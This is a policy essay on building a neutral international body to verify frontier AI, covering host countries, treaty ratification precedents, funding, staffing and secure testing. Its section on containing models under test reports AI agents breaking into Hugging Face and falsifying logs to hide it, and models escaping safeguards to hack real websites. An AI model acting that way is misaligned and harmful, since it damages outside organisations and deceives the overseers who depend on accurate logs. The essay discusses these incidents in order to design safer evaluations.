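The other strategy starts with something small that both leading powers already want. Their incident channel is the obvious candidate. They could build on it in stages:

1. The two governments agree what counts as a serious AI incident and how quickly they must report one.
2. They send a sealed copy of each report to a neutral operator, which records the time. If one government later accuses the other of hiding an incident, the operator can show what it received and when.
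3. The operator runs a few agreed tests on models from both countries and gives both governments the scores.
4. Inspectors from the operator begin visits to declared data centres.

The governments would reveal few secrets in the early stages, and they would gain some experience from each stage before deciding on the next. A neutral operator would be useful from the second stage, because neither government would accept the other's records in a dispute. Other countries could also start sending reports then.

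The strategy depends on relations that often break down for reasons unconnected with AI. The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed before the American administration changed. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. A neutral operator might keep working through such a dispute if it had money for several years and standing instructions to continue, but it would receive no new reports from a side that stopped sending them.

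A deal between two powers could also benefit them at everyone else's expense. They might agree to warn only each other about dangerous systems, or set limits that preserved their lead over other countries. At the Bridgetown summit, Guterres called it extremely dangerous that the capacity to weaponise AI was concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. The charter could reduce this risk by requiring the operator to pass warnings to any country in danger.

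Only the bilateral strategy leads directly to the assurance that rivals most need, but it is also the one other governments can do least to bring about. Middle powers could therefore build a small operator now, with tested procedures and a staff acceptable to both sides, and offer its services to the US-China channel. If Washington and Beijing declined, the operator could still run evaluations for its founders. The main danger is that its founders would give it tasks that made it look like their own agency, which would make it useless as a go-between.

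### How to tell whether the interest is real

A government can sign a declaration without intending to do anything, so a signature is weak evidence that it is serious about verification. Commitments that are harder to make, such as accepting foreign inspectors at home, deserve more weight. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a government is serious. If 90 percent of serious governments would sign a declaration, but so would 70 percent of the others, a signature raises the estimate only to about 36 percent. If half of serious governments would accept inspectors, but only 5 percent of the others would, accepting them raises the estimate to about 81 percent.

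Funding is the easiest commitment to check. The September call did not specify an amount or who would pay. Guaranteed funding for at least five years would show more interest than a grant that governments had to renew annually, especially if no single country provided most of the funding. Even tens of millions of dollars a year would let an evaluator hire staff, though the IAEA spends several times that on safeguards.

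Granting access is stronger evidence of commitment, because it means giving up some secrecy as well as money. A company could promise the body its models before release, and its home government could promise in writing not to interfere. The best evidence would be access that continued during a dispute. Britain's institute regained its access after a few weeks, which is mildly encouraging, but Britain is a close American ally, and the institute received no guarantee of access to the next model.

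An American or Chinese decision to admit foreign inspectors to even one civilian data centre at home would be the strongest evidence that a neutral body could succeed, stronger than many further signatures on the calls of 2026. The middle powers have less to hide and could go first. Norway or France could invite inspectors from several countries, including China, to one of its public computing sites. This would reveal little about either country's intentions towards frontier AI, but it would give the inspectors practice and let the larger powers see how much an inspection exposes.

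## Winning support at home, in the host country and in the countries inspected

Foreign inspectors can enter a data centre only if the country's law allows it, so even a president who supports inspections may need lawmakers and companies to agree. The country where the body is based must also agree to host it, and must remain willing to when the body becomes a nuisance or a target.

### Swiss voters and flexible neutrality

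On 27 September 2026 the Swiss voted on writing a stricter form of neutrality into their constitution. The Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* summarises the proposal, which declared Swiss neutrality "perpetual and armed" and would have barred the country from joining or cooperating with a defence alliance unless someone attacked Switzerland or was about to. It would also have banned sanctions on states at war, except for UN sanctions and measures to stop others evading sanctions. The government would have had to use neutrality in its work as a mediator.

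Voters rejected the proposal by 70.15 percent to 29.85 percent on a turnout of 47.06 percent, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti, so about a third of all eligible voters voted against it and 14 percent for it. cash.ch's *Neutralitätsinitiative* reports that every canton rejected it, with opposition ranging from 51.8 percent in Ticino to 79.9 percent in Basel-Stadt, although its supporters had a campaign budget of more than 5.5 million francs.

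Swiss voters rejected a stricter form of neutrality, but Fabio Wasserfallen, a political scientist at the University of Bern, says in The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin* that they like neutrality and approve of how the government currently applies it. Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said the government would keep deciding on economic sanctions case by case, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026). However, Helen Keller, a professor of international law in Zurich, says in Deutschlandfunk's *Schweizer lehnen Abschottung durch strikte Neutralität ab* that everyone favours neutrality and each person understands something different by it.

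The result means that Switzerland could still impose sanctions on a member of an AI body based there. If Switzerland joined European sanctions against a Chinese chip company, for example, the body might be unable to pay for the company's equipment or bring its engineers to Geneva. The body's agreement with the Swiss government would have to exempt the body's staff, payments and equipment from Swiss sanctions.

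A "yes" would have removed much of this risk, but Western governments could have seen stricter neutrality as a concession to Russia, even if the text treated all countries alike. Moscow had urged the Swiss to support the proposal, The Straits Times reports, and left-wing opponents called it a "pro-Putin initiative".

### Popular neutrality and modest defence in Austria

Austria shows that people can value neutrality highly without wanting to pay much for it. More than three-quarters of Austrians support it, but *Neutrality Under Pressure* (Bachmann, 2026) reports that defence spending fell to around 0.6 percent of national income in the late 2010s and had recovered only to 0.8 percent by 2025. The government now plans to reach 2 percent by 2032. Only about a third of Austrians say they would fight for their country, compared with more than 80 percent in Finland or Sweden, according to research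 Bachmann cites.

Austria's parliament could repeal the Neutrality Act by a two-thirds majority without a referendum, although many Austrians believe one is required.

A poll that asked people whether they wanted an international AI body would be weak evidence of support, because they could approve of one without considering the burdens it would impose. Founders would learn more by asking about specific burdens, such as the annual contribution, the electricity the body's computers would use, or the risk that a foreign power might attack them.

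### How Geneva's voters accepted CERN

The clearest precedent for consent to a particular site is the vote on CERN. In June 1953, voters in the canton of Geneva rejected an initiative that would have banned the laboratory, a result reported in Physics Today's *European Physics Laboratory* (1953).

The communist Swiss Workers' Party had collected 7,634 signatures for the initiative. The communists objected that the Soviet Union had no part in the laboratory, and a "national group" worried about Swiss neutrality, according to Genève internationale's *CERN*. William Rappard, a critic who had helped to bring the League of Nations to Geneva, asked whether Hitler's Germany would have respected Swiss territory if such an institute had been there. Other opponents feared dangerous emissions and bombing in wartime, according to a history from the municipality of Meyrin, where the laboratory stands.

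Supporters answered that the research would serve science and have no military purpose. They pointed out that the University of Zurich already ran small accelerators in the middle of a city, and that the laboratory would bring money to Geneva.

The voters rejected the ban by 16,539 to 7,332, with 69 percent against, according to CERN's *Where to build?* (Genève internationale gives 16,528 votes against). Fewer people voted for the ban than had signed the petition for it. Switzerland signed the CERN convention the following month, after assurances that the research would be strictly scientific and that CERN would publish all its results.

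An AI body could not give Geneva the same assurances, because an inspectorate would hold secret information about foreign data centres and a body that built frontier models would have to keep their weights secret. A foreign army or intelligence service would also have more reason to want what the body held, which would make Rappard's question harder to answer. The founders could still publish the body's rules, ban military work and tell residents what was on the site. They would probably do better to seek consent for a specific facility than for AI cooperation in general.

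### A procedure for choosing the host

The founders could put each possible host through five tests.

1. *Legal neutrality or accepted impartiality.* Ask the American and Chinese governments privately whether they would send staff and secrets there. A country that either of them rejects is out, whatever its legal status.
2. *Public consent.* Find out who can approve the site and who can later close it. Where the law allows, get a vote in parliament or a referendum on the actual facility.
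3. *Power and computing capacity.* Work out what the body needs for its first five years and check that the host can supply it.
4. *Exposure to export controls and sanctions.* List the chips, software, banks and staff that one outside government could cut off.
5. *Distance from alliances.* Look at foreign bases, military transit and intelligence sharing as well as formal membership.

A country should have to pass the first test before anyone compares it with others on the remaining tests. Adding up scores across all the tests would be misleading, because cheap electricity can't make up for a location that China or the United States refuses to use.

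Whether a host country can supply enough electricity depends heavily on the body's job. At the earlier rough figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 high-end chips, an evaluation laboratory with 1,000 chips would need about 1 megawatt, which most developed countries could easily supply. A training site with a million chips would need about 1,000 megawatts. Switzerland uses about 57 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or an average of 6,500 megawatts, so the training site would add about 15 percent to national demand.

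Nearly every host would depend on American chip exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on the number of advanced AI chips that most countries could buy. It exempted 18 close partners, but not Switzerland, Austria or the United Arab Emirates. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, but a host could face similar limits in the future. The founders should get a written American promise to allow deliveries, and keep enough spare hardware to continue for a year or two without them.

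### What Switzerland is planning

Switzerland wants a role in AI diplomacy. It will host the fifth international AI summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of CERN, as its delegate. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports that the event should cost about 6 million francs and that sponsors must not exert undue influence on it.

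The Swiss government's aims for the 2027 AI summit in Geneva are fairly modest. It wants to promote innovation and trustworthy AI, and it is inviting mainly ministers rather than heads of government. The responsible minister, Albert Rösti, favours minimal regulation. But members of all six groups in the lower house have asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit, provide more resources and work towards results that others can check, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*.

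Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament and one of the sponsors, says the government now recommends accepting their motion. In Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, he proposes turning the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity into an independent AI testing centre whose findings would be recognised internationally, modelled on the Spiez Laboratory, which does this kind of work for chemical and biological hazards. Support from every parliamentary group makes a later change of government less likely to end the project. But the motion is about a summit and doesn't commit anyone to hosting inspectors or paying for them.

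Switzerland's place in European AI projects is less secure. When the European Commission announced plans for a "CERN for AI" in 2025, a spokeswoman said such an initiative was normally for EU countries and the reference to CERN was symbolic. In Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, says Swiss access would depend solely on political choices. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations thought at the time that Switzerland still had a chance because the locations were still undecided. The seven founders of the European Future AI Initiative are all EU members.

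Exclusion could help a neutral body a little, because a Swiss seat would look less like part of a European bid for AI leadership. It would also deprive the host of money, chips and colleagues. Switzerland has one of the world's most powerful research supercomputers, Alps, but participants in a consultation before the summit said the country lacks commercial-grade AI computing certified for private or regulated work. Some thought its real advantage was the credibility of durable institutions, such as its financial regulator, more than its neutrality. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) reports the consultation and does not claim that the participants represent the Swiss public.

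### Switzerland, Austria and the Emirates compared

Austria and the United Arab Emirates are useful comparisons with Switzerland. Austria is permanently neutral and has hosted the IAEA since 1957. The Emirates will host the 2028 AI summit, the one after Geneva's, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). They also have far larger plans for data centres than Switzerland.

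| Test | Switzerland | Austria | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or accepted as impartial | Permanently neutral, though Russia disputes it | Permanently neutral, long experience as a host | Not neutral in law, good relations with both powers |
| Public consent | Citizens can force a vote | Parliament decides | Rulers decide |
| Power and computing | Strong research computer, limited room for a builder | Enough for an inspectorate | Enough for a builder, if planned sites open |
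| Export controls and sanctions | American chips, own decisions on sanctions | American chips, EU sanctions | American chips under licence, few sanctions of its own |
| Distance from alliances | Outside NATO and the EU, cooperates with both | Outside NATO, inside the EU | American forces on its territory |

Austria's main disadvantage is that it belongs to the European Union. Swissinfo's *Austria, Costa Rica and Malta* explains that Austria can use "constructive abstention" to stay out of some joint foreign policy decisions, as it has done over arms for Ukraine. It has still supported every EU sanctions package against Russia. NATO countries also sent more than 3,000 military transports across Austria in 2024, according to Bachmann. However, Austria and Switzerland refused to let American military aircraft cross their airspace for the war in Iran. These refusals annoyed a powerful friend,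 which makes them better evidence of impartiality than a constitutional commitment to neutrality.

The Emirates could supply the most electricity, and in 2025 they agreed with the United States on plans for a 5,000-megawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. But the United States controls the campus's chip supply and calls the Emirates a major defence partner, so China might doubt that a body based there could resist American pressure. The Emirates also lack free elections and an independent parliament, which would make it hard for founders to know whether the public supported the body or whether that support would outlast a change of policy by the country's rulers.

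For an inspectorate, Switzerland seems slightly better than Austria because it makes its own decisions on sanctions. Vienna would be a good alternative because it already has a large community of inspectors and diplomats. None of the three seems suitable as the only site of a neutral builder. Such a body could put its headquarters in Switzerland or Austria and spread its computers across several countries, although the public at each extra site would have to consent.

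### How the US Senate let in chemical weapons inspectors

A country can volunteer to host an AI verification body, but the body also needs access to countries that did not volunteer. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. The Senate's debate on the Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty that allows inspections can win that vote, and what powers the inspectors may lose in the process.

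The United States signed the convention in January 1993. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee from 1995, opposed it. Supporters called off a vote in September 1996 because they expected to lose. Helms let the convention reach the Senate floor the next spring after the Clinton administration agreed to reorganise the foreign policy agencies roughly as he wanted. The Senate approved it by 74 to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it came into force. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted for it.

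The chemical industry probably made a large difference. Its main trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had helped negotiators design inspections that protected trade secrets. The treaty restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, and the association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. Senators who worried about the burden on business could therefore hear from chemical companies that they preferred the treaty. The armed forces had little need for chemical weapons, because a 1985 law already required them to destroy most of the stockpile.

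The Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval of the treaty, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to implement it. Three of the resulting restrictions would matter greatly if lawmakers copied them for AI.

| Rule for chemical inspections | Possible AI version | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Samples may not leave the United States for analysis | Models and logs may not leave | Small, if the body can run its own tests on site |
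| Inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses entry | The same | Delay that could hide a short training run |
| The president may refuse an inspection on national security grounds | The same | Potentially no access to any leading laboratory |

The ban on exporting samples weakened chemical inspection because the OPCW normally checks results by sending samples to laboratories in different countries. An AI inspector can more easily work on site. The body could bring sealed equipment into an American data centre, test the model there and take away only the score.

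A warrant protects a company against unreasonable searches, but waiting for one could delay inspectors until a run is over. In the earlier example, a cluster of a million chips finished a run of 10^26 operations in under three days, so inspectors might miss it if a judge took a week. Permanent meters and tamper-evident records would make the delay less harmful, provided the treaty required companies to have them in place beforehand.

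The president's power to refuse an inspection is the most serious restriction. In chemical inspection, it could protect a military laboratory and leave most of the industry open. But a president could plausibly say that every frontier AI laboratory affects national security. An AI treaty would need at least a short list of sites that nobody could close completely to inspectors, with screens, escorts or automatic equipment for the most sensitive areas.

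Even after the vote, lawmakers and officials took time to write the rules, and inspections of American chemical plants began only in 2000. A similar three-year delay would be very long for frontier AI.

### Why the test-ban treaty lost

In September 1996, President Clinton became the first leader to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions and has a worldwide network of instruments to detect them. A poll in 1999 found that about 82 percent of Americans wanted the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate rejected it on 13 October that year, with 48 votes in favour, 51 against and one senator voting "present".

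Helms had held no full hearings on the treaty for two years. When Democrats demanded action, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, offered a vote within about two weeks. Supporters accepted before they had enough votes to win, then tried to back out. Sixty-two senators from both parties signed a letter asking for a delay, but a small group of Republicans insisted on going ahead. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty.

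Some opponents had serious technical objections. They doubted that the instruments could detect very small explosions or that computer models and laboratory work could keep American warheads reliable without tests. Cautious testimony from the heads of the weapons laboratories did not settle the argument. Clinton offered safeguards, including a promise to consider leaving the treaty if the warheads needed testing, but most Republicans were not persuaded.

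The test ban treaty lacked several advantages that the chemical convention had. No large industry expected to lose exports if the Senate rejected it, and the nuclear arsenal still mattered greatly to the armed forces. Few of the people who favoured a test ban in polls were likely to change their vote over it. Partisan anger after Clinton's impeachment in 1998 and 1999 also hurt the treaty, and two cases are too few to prove which factor was decisive.

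### What the Senate might do with an AI treaty

Like the test ban, an AI treaty would be important to national security, and like the chemical convention, it would require access to private companies. Both generals and executives could therefore object. If one party held 53 US Senate seats and supported the treaty unanimously, the treaty would still need 14 votes from the other side.

Americans could come to support or oppose an AI treaty. In a Gallup survey published in 2025, about 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Almost as many thought it important that the United States have more advanced AI than other countries, so most respondents must have held both views. Supporters of a treaty could appeal to the desire for safety, while opponents could argue that foreign inspectors would give away the country's lead.

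People in other countries might find a neutral inspector easier to accept. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. This is some evidence that neither the United States nor China could easily win trust as everyone's inspector. The survey did not test support for a binding inspection treaty with a known cost, so it is weak evidence of how firm opinion would be in a campaign.

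AI companies have not backed a treaty the way chemical manufacturers backed the chemical weapons treaty in 1997. Altman's request for common international tests and some companies' signatures on the Paris Call fall well short of accepting foreign inspectors in a data centre. The chemical companies had an easier choice because the treaty banned weapons they did not sell, whereas AI inspectors would examine the AI companies' most valuable products.

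The companies might move closer to the chemical industry's position if they lost customers by staying outside. A rule that made access to foreign markets depend on inspections would help, particularly if the companies had helped to design the inspections. Founders could start with trial inspections at willing companies and publish what each visit cost and which secrets it exposed. Without those results, senators would have only competing guesses, as they did about parts of the test ban.

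Congress has shown some interest in domestic controls on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a federal programme to evaluate the most advanced AI systems. Developers would have to join it before releasing such systems. A law like that could later let the government share the results with an international body.

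Foreign involvement could be much harder to win support for. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department whether a British research centre on AI governance should have registered as a foreign agent because of its work on American policy. An inspection team with Chinese members at an American data centre would certainly meet stronger opposition. To reduce that opposition, American inspectors could escort every team, and a congressional committee could receive the same reports as the president.

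A president could avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement. This is faster and may be enough for exchanging incident reports. But the next president can usually abandon it just as easily, which happened with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. It also can't by itself give foreign inspectors a legal right to enter a private building. A law passed by ordinary majorities in both houses would be stronger than an executive agreement and easier to get than 67 Senate votes.

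### Judging support in China

In China, the Communist Party leadership decides on important treaties before the Standing Committee of the legislature ratifies them. Newspapers and opposition politicians can't openly campaign against the leadership's choice, so there is no equivalent of the Senate fight over the test ban. Opinion polls are hard to interpret, because people may be careful about criticising official policy.

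This makes approval easier to get, but it is harder to tell how much support lies behind it. The leadership can accept or abandon a treaty quickly, with little debate. Ministries, the military, companies and local governments may still resist in private. Local governments would matter particularly to a chip register, because many have supported data centres and might not want to report unused or illegally imported hardware.

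China's record with the two weapons treaties suggests judging a country's cooperation by what its officials do after signing, not only by whether it ratifies. China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since admitted several hundred OPCW inspections. It signed the test ban in 1996 and has never ratified it, but it has connected monitoring stations to the treaty's network. Many observers think it is waiting for the United States to ratify first.

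For an AI agreement, useful signs would include a published law that gives inspectors access, a named agency with a budget, and penalties for companies that make false declarations. Public commitments by companies are weaker evidence. Seventeen Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but may have done so mainly because officials expected it. Technical articles by Chinese experts can show which objections the leadership allows people to discuss.

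The best test of local cooperation would be a practice visit outside Beijing, arranged at short notice. If local officials opened the building, the machines matched the declaration and the operator answered follow-up questions, the central government had probably secured their cooperation. A single successful visit could still be staged, so repeated visits to sites the inspectors picked would be more convincing.

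### Does public support make neutrality last?

The Swiss and Austrian polls come from countries that have long been neutral. People there may support neutrality because they associate it with peace, so high support today doesn't show that public support produced the peace.

Austria gives good reason to suspect this. Warsaw Pact plans from the Cold War assumed an advance into eastern Austria if war broke out with NATO. Bachmann argues that restraint between the two blocs protected the country more than its neutrality did. Austrians still came to see neutrality as part of their national identity, and their support for it rose after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Much of their attachment to neutrality seems to come from the country's success in staying safe, which was largely due to outside circumstances.

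Public support can also disappear quickly, as it did in Finland. Before 2022 most Finns did not want to join NATO. By May that year about three-quarters did, and Finland became a member in April 2023. Its policy of staying outside alliances had lasted for decades, but the public abandoned it within months of deciding that it no longer kept them safe. Public support was therefore probably necessary for the policy to continue, even if the policy's earlier success had created most of that support.

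Winning approval before it has achieved anything seems to help an international body get started. Geneva's voters accepted CERN before it had built anything, and the US Senate agreed to admit chemical weapons inspectors before the OPCW existed. If those votes had failed, CERN might have gone to Denmark, France or the Netherlands, and American chemical plants might have stayed closed to inspectors. But neither vote guaranteed that support would last.

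An AI body would have to earn lasting support while it was still new. It could try to do this by offering services that people notice, such as warning hospitals about a dangerous software weakness. But its inspectors would eventually have to report a violation by a country that funds them. A poll taken in that country a month later, asking whether the inspectors should be allowed back, would be a much better measure of support than any poll taken before the body opened.

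## Making the body ready before it is needed

To be hard to deceive and hard to shut down, a neutral AI body needs expert staff, computers, secure premises, dependable money, practised procedures and protection for any secrets it holds. Governments can prepare most of these before they agree on a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union prepared in a similar way in 1988, when they measured each other's nuclear tests. Governments have also built a worldwide network to monitor a nuclear test ban that is still not in force.

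### What exists today

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-equipped public evaluator of AI. It reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public computers worth over £1.5 billion. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's testers found major safety gaps in every leading model they examined and needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. But the institute has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they trained their best models. An inspectorate that had to confirm the size of a training run would need that information.

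The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, a third of it from a temporary loan. The article adds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on new models listed several weaknesses found by the British institute but none found by the American one.

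Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes. An international network of institutes started in November 2024 with ten members, not including China. Its members mainly compare testing methods. The UN's scientific panel has 40 experts, who assess existing research and do not test models. Accascina points out that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. The small testing unit he proposes could start with what the UN already owns, such as its International Computing Centre.

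The test-ban organisation in Vienna is a useful comparison. It reports nearly 300 staff from more than 90 countries and a budget of about $130 million a year (CTBTO, 2026).

| Body | People | Money per year | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million (about $88 million) | Leading models before release, if companies agree |
| CAISSI | Less than a third of the British number | About $15 million | Models, under voluntary agreements |
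| Network of institutes | Its members' staff | Its members' budgets | What members choose to share |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Support from the UN secretariat | Existing research |
| Test-ban organisation | Nearly 300 | About $130 million | Data from its own worldwide sensors |

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that a fully equipped national evaluator would cost $84 million a year and a minimal one $26 million. Neither figure includes inspectors in data centres. Adding the test-ban organisation's budget to the higher figure, as a crude allowance for monitoring, gives $214 million, about 0.03 percent of the $725 billion that four American technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Governments could therefore afford a capable body, but they would find it harder to staff one quickly and let it work without interference.

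### Hiring against company salaries

The British institute pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many of its staff gave up company packages worth millions. The Institute for Progress assumes nearly the same salary and a full cost of $350,000 per person, so 150 specialists would cost $52.5 million a year. Doubling their salaries would be affordable, since it would at most double that total. Paying each of them $2 million would cost $300 million in salaries alone.

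The body would therefore have to attract people partly through the work. It could let them study models from rival companies and countries, which no single company can offer. Contracts of three or four years would suit people who want to return to industry, but staff might then be lenient with a future employer. A waiting period before they join a company they have inspected would reduce that risk.

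Staff would also have to give up any shares in AI companies. Ian Hogarth, who now chairs the British institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. But opponents can still use someone's past job against them. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of the American institute. Transformer reports that hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason.

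Outsiders can judge the body's staff by how many technical posts are vacant, how long people stay, and whether the staff can run a difficult test without the developer's help. The body has already failed if its reports mostly repeat what the developer told it, even if all its posts are filled.

### Money and independence

The American institute kept testing models in 2026 but lost control of its results. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about the reported order (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In October the White House was planning to bring three of the institute's senior officials under its own direction, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

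The institute is a national agency that serves national interests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks that include guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and ensuring American dominance of international standards. A neutral body would have failed if one government could choose its leaders and decide who saw its results, no matter how good its tests were.

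Money is the other way to control an evaluator. A reserve fund gives the body time to find new money if a member stops paying. If the reserve equals R years of full spending and the members who leave paid a share s of the budget, it fills the gap for

R ÷ s years

The United States pays 22 percent of the UN's regular budget and China about 20 percent. If the AI body used the same shares and kept one year's spending in reserve, it could replace the American contribution for about four and a half years. If both countries stopped paying, the reserve would last about two years and five months. Without a reserve, the body would have to cut staff almost at once.

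The body should publish each member's share, the size of the reserve and the date when its guaranteed money runs out. It should also refuse gifts from the companies it tests. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in credits for using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Such support may suit a research laboratory, but critics could easily use it to argue that an evaluator wasn't independent. Financial pressure could also be less visible, for example if a director held back an awkward finding until after the budget vote.

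### Computers and rehearsals

The body needs enough computers to run its tests without asking a company or its host for permission. If the work had to wait for a cloud company's approval, that company or its government could stop it. Inspectors could check that the computers are available by arriving without notice and asking for a full test that day. The Institute for Progress budgets 8 percent as much for compute as for staff and overheads, so computers would probably be a small part of the body's costs.

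Rehearsals can show whether the procedures work. Members could hide a training run in one of several data centres and run ordinary work in the others, to test whether inspectors find the hidden run and whether they raise false alarms. The body should publish the results, including failures.

Even if inspectors found the hidden run in all 20 trials, their true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, because a team that misses one run in seven has roughly a 5 percent chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. The trials would also have to change from year to year, or the inspectors would only learn to find the kinds of runs they had seen before.

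### Protecting secrets

Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found it may be impossible to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights without government help. This is a problem for a neutral body, because a government that protected the body's computers might also gain access to them.

The safest approach is for the body to hold very little sensitive material, which is another reason to test models at the developer's site. If it has to keep a model for a time, it could encrypt the weights and divide the key among officials from several countries, so that no one country's officials could unlock them alone. It should delete its working copies on a fixed date with observers present, although the observers could not rule out that a copy had been stolen earlier.

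Security experts from rival members could take turns searching the premises for listening devices and trying to get in without permission. Each member could also give the body a harmless file with a hidden mark and watch for it elsewhere. If the file turned up in another country, the body would know it had a leak. A careful spy might never use the file, so not finding it would prove little.

### Containing the models under test

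An evaluator can also do harm by accident. To find out whether an AI system can attack computer networks, testers let it attack practice targets. If they set up the test badly, the system may reach real networks.

In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three real organisations by its models during misconfigured evaluations. The same month, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In September, it emerged that an OpenAI model had got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

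The UN's scientific panel said the Hugging Face incident had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. In October the British government promised its institute another £120 million. It also set aside £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to rogue-agent incidents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

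An international evaluator would run the same kinds of test, and an accident could be worse for it politically. If an American model escaped from the evaluator's laboratory and damaged a Chinese hospital, Beijing might suspect it was deliberate. The evaluator should therefore run dangerous tests on computers disconnected from outside networks, and have a separate team check the set-up before each test. That team should also keep records where the model cannot change them and have the authority to stop the test.

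Before the first dangerous test, outside specialists should use harmless software to look for a way out of the laboratory while American and Chinese observers watch. If the evaluator cannot pass this trial, it should run only tests that do not involve hacking.

### The experiment of 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, using a formula based largely on explosions in Nevada. The formula overestimated Soviet tests, as van der Vink and Paine explain in *The Politics of Verification* (1993). Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens the waves, so an explosion of the same size looked larger in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested. The formula had also given an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska in 1965.

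In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted that the Soviet figures needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. During the 1980s the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

President Reagan wanted to use a method called CORRTEX instead. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, the shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the size of the explosion. Weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The two governments then agreed that each would let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions on site. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second in Kazakhstan in September.

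In Nevada, the American cables measured 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the treaty limit. Soviet seismic instruments measured 140 kilotons, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned size. American officials had called the seismic method unreliable, but the cables, their preferred method, gave a result only 11 to 16 percent higher. For the Soviet explosion, *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) estimated 118 kilotons from four seismic stations, using a formula from Nevada. The US government refused to release the official yield, so outsiders could not check the estimate.

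One explosion is too few to show which method was better, but two independent methods are usually better than one. If each of Z independent methods is accurate to within a factor K, their combined estimate is accurate to within a factor of

K^(1/√Z)

With K = 2, combining two methods reduces the factor to about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to about 1.5. AI inspectors could combine power readings, network traffic and billing records in the same way to estimate the size of a training run. They would gain much less if the operator controlled the equipment that produced all three, because one fault or trick could affect them all.

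The experiment seems to have improved trust among the scientists. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought its main result was the chance to get to know the American physicists. The James Martin Center says the work made ratification possible in 1990, and the US Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September.

Van der Vink and Paine are more sceptical about the politics, arguing that the treaty waited so long mainly because American officials disagreed about whether to limit testing at all. CORRTEX could not detect a secret test, because using it requires drilling a hole beside the bomb beforehand. A former Pentagon official said that some colleagues liked this limitation, because time spent on CORRTEX delayed a complete test ban.

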